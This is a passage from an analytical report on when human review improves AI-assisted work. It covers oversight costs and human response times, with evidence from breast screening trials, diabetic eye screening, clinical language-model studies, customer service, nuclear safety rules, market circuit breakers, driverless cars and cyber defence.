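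With an overlap of 0.5, the pair does best until the AI's precision reaches about 6.2, and after that the AI does better alone. With an overlap of 0.9, the pair is never best: the person does best alone until the AI's precision reaches 4, and the AI does best alone from then on. As the fourth row shows, a weak AI with a high overlap makes the person do worse than she would alone.

The model assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that the harm from an error grows with the square of its size. These assumptions suit estimates better than yes-or-no decisions such as refunds. The model also assumes that the person knows exactly how precise each source is and makes no mistake except ignoring the overlap. Agarwal's radiologists also gave the AI too little weight, so the model describes them only in part.

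### Does automation eventually win?

Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone will eventually do best if it keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. This is correct in the model, but partly because of how the model represents improvement. The overlap stays fixed as the AI collects more evidence, so the AI also collects more of what the person knows. With an overlap of 0.5, an AI with a precision of 8 has all of the person's evidence, so she has nothing to add.

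Between 6.2 and 8, she still knows something the AI doesn't, but counting their shared evidence twice hurts the result more than her extra knowledge helps it. Training could correct this. In the model, a person who properly allowed for the overlap would never do worse than the AI alone.

However, the gain would be small. When the AI's precision is 7, perfect use of both sources would reduce the error from 0.125 to 0.123, less than 2%, which may not be worth her wages. At least in this example, training people to combine evidence better is therefore a weaker argument for keeping them in the loop than the formal result suggests.

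Information that only the person can obtain is a stronger reason to keep her involved. For example, the AI may never have access to how a damaged table feels when she leans on it. If more than about 22% of her evidence can never reach the AI, and the overlap in what the AI can reach is still 0.5, the AI will run out of new evidence before its precision reaches 6.2. The pair will remain better than the AI alone, however good the AI becomes at using the evidence it has.

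Firms can easily overestimate how much of this information exists. A reviewer may know about a customer's phone call that the AI has no record of, only because nobody has connected the call notes to the AI. Amin and colleagues accept that new sensors or data sources can change the overlap. Before relying on a reviewer's knowledge, the shop should ask whether it could give that knowledge to the AI.

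A better interface could also help by showing the reviewer information she doesn't already have. Suppose a customer has made three claims this month. The reviewer finds this suspicious, and the AI labels the request "likely fraud" for the same reason. If the screen instead showed her that the AI had found the customer's photograph in someone else's claim, she would learn something she could check. Amin and colleagues suggest going further and training AI systems to predict what people miss.

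The evidence on explanations in general is mixed. The 2024 analysis found they made no significant difference, while the 2026 analysis found people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Neither analysis isolates the effect of explanations that separate new evidence from old, so a shop that tried an interface with such explanations would have to run the three-way test on it.

The model also assumes that the person keeps giving her own evidence full weight however good the AI becomes. She could instead accept the AI's answer unless she has a fact that it lacked, which would avoid much of the double-counting without any calculation.

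### Misjudging a better AI

In Amin's model, the person knows how good the AI is. Qi and Wang consider what happens when she doesn't, using the model of a worker with limited time from the discussion of parallel jobs. She spends a fixed time t0 setting up each project. The AI then attempts it, and she reviews and corrects the result for a time t. The project fails only if both the AI and her review fail, which has probability e^(−x−t), where x measures the AI's ability.

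She chooses t to get as many successful projects per hour as possible, which means maximising

(1 − e^(−x−t))/(t0 + t)

But she has to use her estimate of x, while the number of projects that succeed depends on its true value. In the table's example, she has 100 hours, setting up takes an hour, and the AI can complete 21% of projects by itself (x = 0.23).

| | Review per project | Projects attempted | Share that succeed | Successful projects |
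|---|---|---|---|---|
| She works without AI | 1.15 hours | 47 | 68% | 32 |
| She judges the AI correctly | 0.80 hours | 56 | 64% | 36 |
| She thinks the AI is useless | 1.15 hours | 47 | 75% | 35 |
| She thinks the AI completes half of projects by itself | under 1 minute | 99 | 21% | 21 |

Overrating the AI hurts her results far more than underrating it. If she thinks it is useless, she works as carefully as before and loses one successful project. If she thinks it completes half the projects, she almost stops reviewing and finishes a third fewer projects than she would without AI. Qi and Wang prove that large enough overrating always produces a range in which adding AI does harm, while underrating only slows the gains.

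The model assumes that the person and the AI fail independently, which may make the pair look better than it is. If both struggle with the same projects, her review will rescue fewer of them. The model also treats all projects as equally difficult, although a sensible worker would spend longer on those she expects to go wrong.

Experience may not correct a person's beliefs about AI. Qi and Wang note that people often learn whether the AI was right only when they follow its advice, and that new models appear before people have learned how good the old ones were. They also point out that AI slowed down the developers in METR's trial, who still believed afterwards that it had saved them time.

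A shop can easily check whether reviewers underestimate the AI's error rate. Before a three-way test, it can ask them how often they think the AI is wrong, then show them the measured rate. If they believed 1% and the true rate is 5%, they have probably been reviewing too quickly. The shop can repeat the test later to see whether knowing the true rate changed how they work.

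## Evidence from medicine and customer service: where people kept or lowered quality

Some of the best evidence on what happens when an organisation cuts back human checking comes from breast screening. Researchers have compared different checking arrangements on ordinary patients, then waited to see who developed cancer. In customer service, the claims about automation are bolder, but there are far fewer measurements.

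### One reader or two

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could pick out the scans that need only one radiologist (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

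The AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each scan that scored 1 to 9, and two read each scan that scored 10. On scans scoring 8 or more, the AI also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were told to display the marks only after reading the scan themselves. When the AI failed to produce a score, the scan went to standard reading.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
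|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists using AI did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. They also made the final decision on whom to recall for further tests. The AI flagged 655 scans as extremely high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of them. Automatic recall would have brought back about 400 more women, increasing the total number of recalls by over a third.

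Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better test, since they include those that the readers missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results. The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial shows that AI support isn't much worse on this measure, but not that it prevents such cancers.

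The percentage in the last row of the table looks more impressive than it should. It is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the cancers that appeared afterwards. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but, going by the rates, only about 11 fewer that appeared afterwards. The other 65 might have turned up at a later screening, or never. Finding a cancer that would never have caused harm raises the percentage without helping the patient. It is somewhat reassuring that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive and that the mildest kind of non-invasive cancer didn't increase. But the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis.

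MASAI also made two changes at once, removing the second reader from most scans and giving the remaining reader AI assistance. A hospital that used the AI's scores only to reduce the number of readings, without showing radiologists its marks, couldn't rely on these results.

### Why PRAIM is weaker evidence

A larger German study, PRAIM, found a similar benefit. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and a scan counted as AI-supported if at least one used software that displayed the AI's results. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6%. They recalled about the same share of women in both groups.

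Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each scan, sometimes after seeing that the AI had tagged it "normal", so the scans were not assigned at random. Some read the normal scans in the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult cases. This left more cancers to find in the comparison group.

Eisemann and colleagues had to change their planned analysis to give the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group. Before this adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the estimated benefit comes from the adjustment. They found no sign of remaining bias in their checks, but an adjustment can correct only for influences that researchers know about. MASAI's random assignment also balances unknown influences, apart from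 chance differences.

PRAIM's alerts are more direct evidence that the AI helped. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, the software showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists changed their minds about 1,077 of the 2,233 scans that triggered an alert, and 204 of those 1,077 came from women with cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of those cancers anyway. Still, these alerts take human time only when the person and the AI disagree, so they add a check without slowing most of the work.

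### Leaving scans unread

In both studies, at least one person read every scan, so the results support reducing human reading but not eliminating it. There is also little room to reduce it further, because the number of readings can't fall by much more than half while every scan still needs one reader.

To save more reading time, a screening programme has to leave some scans unread. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 57% of scans that the AI tagged as normal. The increase in cancer detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have fallen by 15%.

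Radiologists found only 20 cancers among the 154,891 scans tagged as normal in the AI group, or one in about 7,700. At the average of 39 seconds per reading, one radiologist would spend 84 hours on such scans for each cancer found. A programme short of radiologists might help more women by using those hours elsewhere.

But PRAIM never tested this arrangement, so the result is only a calculation. Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged as normal, compared with 30 seconds on scans without a tag. If the tag made them less careful, a more careful reading might have found more than 20 cancers. The count also leaves out any cancer that both the AI and the radiologists missed.

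A trial of 31,301 women tested the idea more directly. Every woman's scan went through standard double reading, so no woman depended on the AI alone. The same scans went through a second process in parallel, in which the AI passed low-risk scans as normal and two radiologists read the others with AI support. Radiology Business' *Autonomous AI reduces radiologists' breast cancer screening workload in real-world setting* reports that the second process cut radiologists' workload by more than 60% and increased cancer detection by over 15%, but raised recalls by around 14%.

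Programmes also have to plan for scans that the AI can't assess. The UK's GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, covered 17,421 women. A coding error kept 4,992 women's images from reaching the AI, and its exclusion criteria ruled out 1,260 more, together over a third of the eligible women. Better software can prevent the coding error, but a programme that has let its second readers go will still struggle to get scans read when the connection to the AI fails.

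### Eye screening without a clinician

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye and eventually cause blindness. In autonomous screening, a staff member photographs the eyes, and software decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist or come back for the next routine test. No clinician reads the photographs. Sánchez reports that in the main 900-person trial of one such system, the software detected 87.2% of people with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both results met the targets agreed with the US regulator.

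Several features make the task suitable for automation. The software answers one narrow question from a standard kind of photograph. The disease usually develops slowly, so the next test can catch some of the cases the software misses. A specialist examines everyone the software refers and corrects the false alarms.

Without the software, patients also often get no eye examination at all. In the ACCESS trial (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024), all 81 young people offered the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye examination, compared with only 18 of the 83 whom the clinic referred to an eye specialist. A test that misses 13% of cases is a large improvement for people who would otherwise go unexamined, but it may lower the quality of care where specialists already examine everyone.

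If staff can't get a readable photograph, the patient has to see a specialist. In the main trial, the system could read the images of 96% of participants (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Conditions in ordinary clinics can be much worse. In Thai clinics, a different system, developed by Google, rejected 21% of 1,838 images, often because of poor lighting (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020).

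Unreadable images can use up much of the time that automation saves. Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. With the accuracy from the main trial and no unreadable images, the software would refer 171 people, about half of them healthy. At a clinic where 4% of patients had unreadable images, specialists would see 204 people in total. At a clinic where 21% did, they would see 345, about 70% more, even though the software was just as accurate. A better camera or a darker room might save more human time at the second clinic than a better model.

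### Doctors who use language models

AI that highlights possible abnormalities in medical images has often helped doctors find more of them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, in 685 patients. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 54.8% of patients when software highlighted possible growths during the examination, compared with 40.4% without it. The doctor still did the whole examination, so the software improved quality but not speed. There is also some evidence that doctors who rely on such software lose skill.

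The results are less encouraging when an AI discusses a diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave written cases to 50 doctors. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Like the radiologists in the previous section who saw an AI's predictions, these doctors had accurate advice but didn't make more accurate decisions.

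Part of the gap may reflect skill in using the model. The researchers wrote careful instructions for GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors had to write their own.

Later trials found larger gains for doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025) tested 70 clinicians with a system in which the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85% if they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of either group that used it.

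In another trial, Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors what to do next for a patient, such as which treatment to start. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but spent about two minutes longer on each case. The doctors using GPT-4 could plausibly have scored from 9 points lower to 7 points higher than GPT-4 alone.

Better ways of working with the model can therefore help doctors a lot. None of the three trials shows that doctors improved on the model's answer, but the two later ones are too small to rule out a modest improvement. GPT-4 is several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how a doctor would compare with a current model.

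In a written case, somebody has already done much of the doctor's work by questioning and examining the patient, ordering the tests, and leaving out most of what turned out to be irrelevant. In terms of the four stages of automation, the trials tested analysis and decision after a human had gathered the information. In a clinic, a patient may forget to mention a medicine or describe chest pain as indigestion, and the doctor has to work out what to ask next. The trials therefore give no reason to remove the doctor from the consultation, though they do cast doubt on the value of her second opinion once all the facts are written down.

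Evidence from real consultations is starting to appear. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covered 39,849 visits to a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Software read clinicians' notes in the background and alerted them to possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records judged that clinicians with the software made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The share of patients who said they had recovered didn't differ significantly between the two groups. OpenAI, which supplied the model, took part in the study. The study didn't compare the clinicians with an AI working alone.

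### Call-centre agents with AI suggestions

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), the best-known study of AI in customer service, studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. A human agent handled every text chat and could use, edit or ignore the replies the assistant suggested. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

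The least skilled and least experienced agents gained most, at about 30%, and the quality of their work improved too. Agents with two months' experience who used the AI did about as well as those with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. The model was trained on past conversations, including those of the best agents, so its suggestions could pass on their methods to beginners but offered little new to the experts. The suggestions may even have distracted the experts.

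The researchers compared agents who already had the assistant with those still waiting for it. This is stronger than a before-and-after comparison, although the company did not randomize the order for most agents. The study didn't test the AI without people, so it can't show whether the customers needed a human agent. It does show that the gain in speed was modest when a person still conducted every chat. A firm that wants to handle five times as many enquiries with the same staff would have to let the AI answer most of them alone.

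### Klarna's partial reversal

In February 2024 Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced that its AI assistant had held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. The company said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents and made 25% fewer repeat enquiries, and that their problems took less than 2 minutes to resolve, down from 11.

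In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost, which had lowered quality. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a person, while its AI assistant continued to handle most enquiries.

All of this comes from Klarna itself, which published neither the data behind its early claims nor a measurement of the later decline, so outsiders can't tell how much quality fell or for which enquiries. Klarna was also preparing to sell shares, which gave it reasons to advertise its savings and later to reassure customers.

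The reported times would be hard to interpret even if they were exact, because an AI that passes difficult enquiries to people is left with the easy ones. Suppose two-thirds of enquiries are easy and take a person 5 minutes, and the rest take 23, so the average is 11. If the AI handles the easy ones in 2 minutes, it is two and a half times as fast as a person on the same enquiries, although a comparison with the overall average would suggest five and a half times. Satisfaction scores can mislead in the same way. A company could avoid the problem by sending a random sample of enquiries to people and comparing the results.

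Klarna may not be the only company to have changed course. The McKinsey article *One year of agentic AI* mentions companies "rehiring people where agents have failed", but it names none of them and gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how common such reversals are.

### What oversight costs a bank

Cost is the usual argument for taking people out of customer service. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times by an executive at the software company MongoDB, says McKinsey found that human oversight makes up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent.

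The figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, a guide for managers that quotes prices from July 2026. The guide puts the cost of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, at 20 to 25%. It draws on McKinsey's own analysis and client work, but doesn't say how many banks it examined or how it measured the time people spent on oversight. The figure is therefore a consultancy's estimate, and calling it a finding overstates its certainty.

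The 70 to 75% figure for oversight is also a share of variable costs only. The guide treats computing infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent as fixed costs. In one of its examples, an agent that signs up 2,500 new customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers adds about $5,000. This suggests that variable costs are between a third and a half of the total at the lower volume. If oversight were 70 to 75% of those variable costs, it would be roughly 23 to 38% of the full running cost.

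Oversight can make up a high share of costs without the bank reviewing too much. McKinsey expects experts to review 10 to 20% of the agent's runs when signing up customers. If oversight is 75% of variable costs and tokens are 25%, each review costs 15 to 30 times as much as the tokens for one run. If token prices halved, oversight's share would rise to 86% even with no more reviewing.

The total cost can fall sharply even when people account for most of what remains. In another of McKinsey's illustrations, the cost of opening a bank account drops from $50–$150 to $10–$30, with two to four teams of people still overseeing the work. The guide has no figures for the errors those teams prevent, so it gives no basis for cutting that oversight.

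### Results by task

| Task | Role of the person | Effect on speed | Effect on quality | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading breast scans (MASAI) | One radiologist reads most scans; two read the riskiest | 44% fewer readings | 29% more cancers found; no large increase in cancers between screenings | Strong: a large randomised trial, though without data on deaths |
| Reading breast scans (PRAIM) | Two radiologists read every scan; AI alerts them to possible misses | No direct comparison | 17.6% more cancers found, after adjustment | Moderate: very large, but radiologists chose when to use the AI |
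| Passing low-risk breast scans as normal | Two radiologists read only the remaining scans | Over 60% less work | Over 15% more cancers found; about 14% more recalls | Moderate: standard reading continued alongside |
| Screening for diabetic eye disease | Staff take photographs; specialists see referred patients and those with unreadable images | Most patients need no specialist | Finds 87% of cases and clears 91% of healthy people | Good for accuracy; results in use depend on image quality |
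| Finding growths during colonoscopy | A doctor does the whole examination while AI highlights possible growths | No labour saved | Growths found in 54.8% of patients, up from 40.4% | Good: a randomised trial, though without data on later cancers |
| Diagnosing or managing written cases | A doctor decides after consulting a language model | Two minutes slower per case in one trial | Better than doctors without AI in two of three trials; not shown to beat the model alone | Limited: small randomised trials without real patients |
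| Treating patients in Nairobi clinics | A clinician decides; AI checks the notes | Not established | 16% fewer diagnostic errors; no clear change in recovery | Moderate: real patients, but the model's supplier took part |
| Answering support chats with AI suggestions | An agent conducts every chat | 15% more problems resolved per hour | Better for beginners; slightly worse for the best agents | Fairly strong: large, but mostly not randomised |
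| Answering most enquiries by AI (Klarna) | People take the enquiries that the AI passes on | Under 2 minutes instead of 11, according to the company | First described as equal, later as lower | Weak: company statements only |

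## Compare the time available with the time a person needs

In most of the work described so far, a slow reviewer delays the result but does little other harm. A mammogram or a pull request can wait until tomorrow. Other tasks leave only minutes or seconds before the damage occurs, and even good judgement has no effect on them unless the reviewer can use it in time.

### Adding up the time

To prevent harm, a person has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, and act. The machinery also needs time to detect the fault and alert her, and then to respond to what she does. She can prevent the harm only if

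time to notice + understand + decide + act < time until harm − time to raise the alarm − time for the action to take effect

Suppose the refund desk's AI pays large refunds by itself, but notifies a reviewer and gives her 20 minutes to stop each payment. The alert arrives at once and her decision to stop a payment takes effect immediately, so she has the full 20 minutes.

| Step | Typical case | Slow case |
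|---|---|---|
| Notice the message | 2 min | 10 min |
| Understand the request | 10 min | 16 min |
| Decide | 4 min | 8 min |
| Stop the payment | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total | 17 min | 35 min |

In the typical case she finishes with three minutes to spare. In the slow case the money leaves 15 minutes before she can stop it. The shop should plan for the slow case, because the requests that take longest to understand are often the doubtful ones, where a review is most useful. The shop should also time whole responses instead of adding up the slowest time for each step, since few people are slow at every step of the same response.

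Late vetoes lower the catch rate. If reviewers finish 60% of their reviews within the window, and finishing in time is unrelated to whether a request is wrong, they stop 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the bad payments instead of 70%. With a five-minute window they would stop almost none. Reviewers would still have a veto under the shop's procedures, and might be blamed for payments they could not have stopped, but in practice the AI would be working alone. Any time a request waits in a queue before a reviewer opens it lowers the catch rate further.

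When a person can't respond in the time available, an organisation can automate the response, slow the process down, or put the system into a safe state until she responds. The refund desk can easily hold the money until she answers, but reactors, stock markets and moving cars are harder to pause safely.

### Automatic protection in nuclear plants

In its 2024 guide for inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems*, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. The plant should then stay safe for roughly half an hour without anyone acting, so designers have to provide enough cooling water, for example, to last that long.

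The half-hour starts when the control room shows that a safety system is needed. WENRA, the association of western European regulators, counts from the event that caused the problem, so under its rule a slow alarm uses up some of the operators' time.

The 30-minute figure rests on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an emergency begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms they don't yet understand. ONR acknowledges that the figure doesn't come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need, which would differ between plants and faults, so it shouldn't be used as a measurement of human speed.

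The designer still has to add up the times for anything operators must do later. Suppose they have to open a valve within 50 minutes of the alarm, and opening it takes 12 minutes. If analysis shows they would be ready to act after 20 minutes, the designer still assumes in the safety case that they start at 30 and finish at 42, leaving an eight-minute margin. If they need 40 minutes to understand the fault, they finish at 52 and the design fails.

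The US nuclear regulator's guidance for reviewing reactor designs (NRC, 2016) calls for operating crews to rehearse the emergency in a simulator. Their average time must be no longer than the designers' estimate, and every crew's time plus a safety margin must fit within the time available. One acceptable margin is the longest time that operators would need to recover from any single plausible mistake. If crews can't meet the test, the designers should consider automation.

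The guidance also calls for considering what else the operators might be doing. At one plant, the leader of the fire brigade had been called to a drug test when a fire broke out. He stayed because staff who didn't complete the test in time counted as unfit for duty, so the brigade worked without a leader for about 30 minutes. A response time measured with everyone at their posts would not have accounted for his absence.

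Under ONR's principles, operators can still start an automated safety system early or repair one that has failed, but they shouldn't be able to switch off one that is responding correctly. They might misread the state of the reactor, as operators did in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island when they cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically. A refund desk could similarly let any clerk stop the AI's payments but let only a manager raise its payment cap.

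The half-hour is also too cautious for some jobs. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who is already watching the load, faces few possible faults and always responds by stopping the crane. She has very little to understand or decide, so most of the usual delay disappears. An organisation can sometimes make a person fast enough by simplifying her choice in this way, but only if stopping is always the right response.

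### Pausing the stock market

An exchange can stop trading, but no regulator can suspend the physical laws that govern a reactor's heat. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the main US share indices, already down about 4% that day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Trading did not pause across the market because the rule then in force required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index.

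US regulators afterwards approved tighter rules, which exchanges introduced in 2013.

| What sets off the pause | Length |
|---|---|
| The S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close | 15 minutes |
| It falls 13% | 15 minutes |
| It falls 20% | The rest of the day |
| A single share stays at the edge of its permitted price range for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |

The 7% and 13% pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of a normal trading day. Shares in most large companies can trade within 5% of their average price over the previous five minutes, and this range is wider near the close. Fifteen minutes gives a trading firm time to read the news, check whether its own software is at fault, and cancel orders it no longer wants.

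The most striking evidence for pauses comes from the crash. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, the Chicago exchange's software stopped trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. But hardly anyone can notice a pause, understand it and act within five seconds, so most of the orders that arrived during it must have come from computers or from people who had already decided to buy. The episode therefore supports slowing machines down, but it doesn't show that human judgement helped.

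The 15-minute pause took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. On three of those days, the S&P 500 closed below the level at which trading had stopped. The pauses exist to give people time, not to support prices, so these further declines don't show that they failed. Nobody can tell whether the pauses made the declines larger or smaller, because there was no comparable market that kept trading.

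Pauses can also cause the falls they are meant to interrupt, because traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell first. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and a full close after a 7% fall. Both took effect on two of the first four trading days. On the second of these days, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the rule. The narrow gap between the two thresholds probably encouraged people to rush to sell, although Chinese shares were falling for other reasons too.

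### Cars that hand back control

A car on a motorway can't just pause, but it can slow down and stop. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets approval conditions for systems that keep a car in its lane without further input from the driver. The original rules, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the amended version allows up to 130 km/h. Both versions apply only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

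While the system is on, it drives the car and must handle every situation, including its own failures. The driver can override it at any time, but she isn't expected to catch its mistakes and may be using the car's screen for something else. When she needs to take over, the system issues a "transition demand" and switches the screen off.

Whether the system can hand control to the driver depends on how much warning it has. A motorway exit is known in advance, so the system can prompt her to take over before the car gets there. It may detect roadworks or bad weather only on the way, but can still prompt her. If a collision is imminent, it has to brake or swerve by itself. Under the regulation, a collision is imminent if avoiding it would take braking of at least 5 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h, this means a stationary obstacle less than about 130 metres ahead, which the car would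 reach within about 3.6 seconds if it didn't brake.

After a transition demand, the driver normally has at least ten seconds before the system begins what the regulation calls a minimum risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop in its lane. If there is a severe failure, the system may begin the manoeuvre at once. A car at 130 km/h covers about 360 metres in those ten seconds, and the system has to keep driving safely throughout.

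Ten seconds is probably enough for a driver to take the wheel, but someone who was watching a film may need longer to work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. The rule is still sound because the car stops if the driver never responds. This relies on the stop being safe, though, and a stationary car in a motorway lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it.

### Driverless taxis that ask for advice

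The person who might help a driverless taxi works in an office, possibly on another continent. At Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, the car does all the driving, even while it is getting help. When a situation is ambiguous, the car sends a question to a remote assistant, who might suggest a path round an obstacle, and the car can use or reject the advice. Waymo wrote to Senator Edward Markey, who investigated the industry in 2026, that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average and that the car usually resolves the question before the answer arrives.

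Other companies divide the work similarly. The driverless-lorry company Aurora says that if nobody answers, its lorry carries out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Tesla is an exception, since its remote staff can drive a car as a last resort. They can take control only at 2 mph or less, and can't exceed 10 mph. At 10 mph a car covers 4.5 metres a second, so the speed limit partly makes up for the delay in driving from a distance.

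Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026, for 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week. The service has since grown. *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026) reports more than half a million rides a week in November, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports a fleet of 4,488 cars. The ratio of cars to assistants may have changed, but Waymo hasn't published a newer count of its assistants.

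Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars request help. All seven companies that Senator Edward J. Markey questioned refused to disclose it, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Waymo's February figures do limit how much staff time each ride could have used. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply 11,760 hours a week, so even if they were always busy, they could have spent only about 1.8 minutes on each ride on average. Human speed therefore can't be limiting most of the driving, although a few rides could still need a lot of help.

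The senator's report emphasizes the connection delay, which Waymo puts at a median of 150 milliseconds each way for its US offices and 250 for those abroad. The extra fifth of a second per round trip could matter for a person steering a car remotely, but it adds little for an assistant who takes several seconds to look at the scene and reply. In that case, the car's ability to stay safe while it waits matters far more.

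The car also cannot be relied on to reject bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites an investigation by the US transport safety board into a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. The car had asked for help, and the answer made the outcome worse.

A more basic weakness is that a car requests help only if its software detects that it might need it. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from motorways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction, as Nusca reports. Another had tried to get round police cars that were slowing traffic. More remote staff can't prevent this kind of error if the car doesn't call them. Waymo stopped driverless passenger trips on motorways in all its markets but kept testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

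The same article gives Waymo's own estimate that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. If that is accurate, the cars handle urgent situations well without human help. The motorway incidents concern whether a car can detect when a situation has moved beyond what it can handle, which is a separate problem.

### Intruders in a computer network

People disagree more about cyber defence, because an intruder sets the pace and a mistaken defence can be expensive. The security company CrowdStrike measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first entry and their move to a second machine. It put the average for criminal intrusions at 29 minutes in 2025, down from 48 in 2024, and the fastest case at 27 seconds. CrowdStrike sells rapid detection and counts only the intrusions it saw, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

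Suppose a slow analyst needs 25 minutes to notice an alert, investigate it and disconnect the machine. She would stop the average intruder with four minutes to spare if the alert came immediately, but she would have no chance against the fastest. The test should therefore assume a fast attacker as well as a slow defender.

Security software therefore often acts before a person reviews the decision. Microsoft's Defender, for example, can cut a suspect device off from the network or disable a user's account without waiting for an analyst. But organisations can set it to require approval before it removes files from core system folders, where a mistake could stop the computer from working. Shutting down a hospital's records system or a factory's control system usually requires a person's approval too.

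The cost of a false alarm largely explains this division. Suppose 2% of alerts are real, an intruder has a 50% chance of spreading to other machines before an analyst can act, and an intrusion that spreads costs the firm $500,000. Automatically disconnecting the machine then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × $500,000 = $5,000 per alert.

| Machine | Cost of disconnecting it wrongly | Average cost of false alarms per alert (98%) | Average saving per alert | Better choice |
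|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee's laptop | $100 | $98 | $5,000 | Disconnect it automatically |
| The server that takes orders | $50,000 | $49,000 | $5,000 | Wait for an analyst |

Automatically disconnecting the server is worthwhile only if at least one alert in six is real. The firm could look for a less disruptive automatic response, such as blocking the server's connections to other internal machines while still letting it take orders. That might contain the intruder long enough for an analyst to decide what else to do.

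Like the refund desk's errors, false alarms can share a cause, which isn't included in the calculation. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software made it identify an essential Windows file as a virus, and computers in many organisations restarted repeatedly. An intruder who learns what triggers a disconnection might also set off alerts on purpose. Capping the number of automatic disconnections per hour would limit the damage in both cases, but it would also slow the defence against a real attack that is spreading widely.

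### When the fast response does the damage

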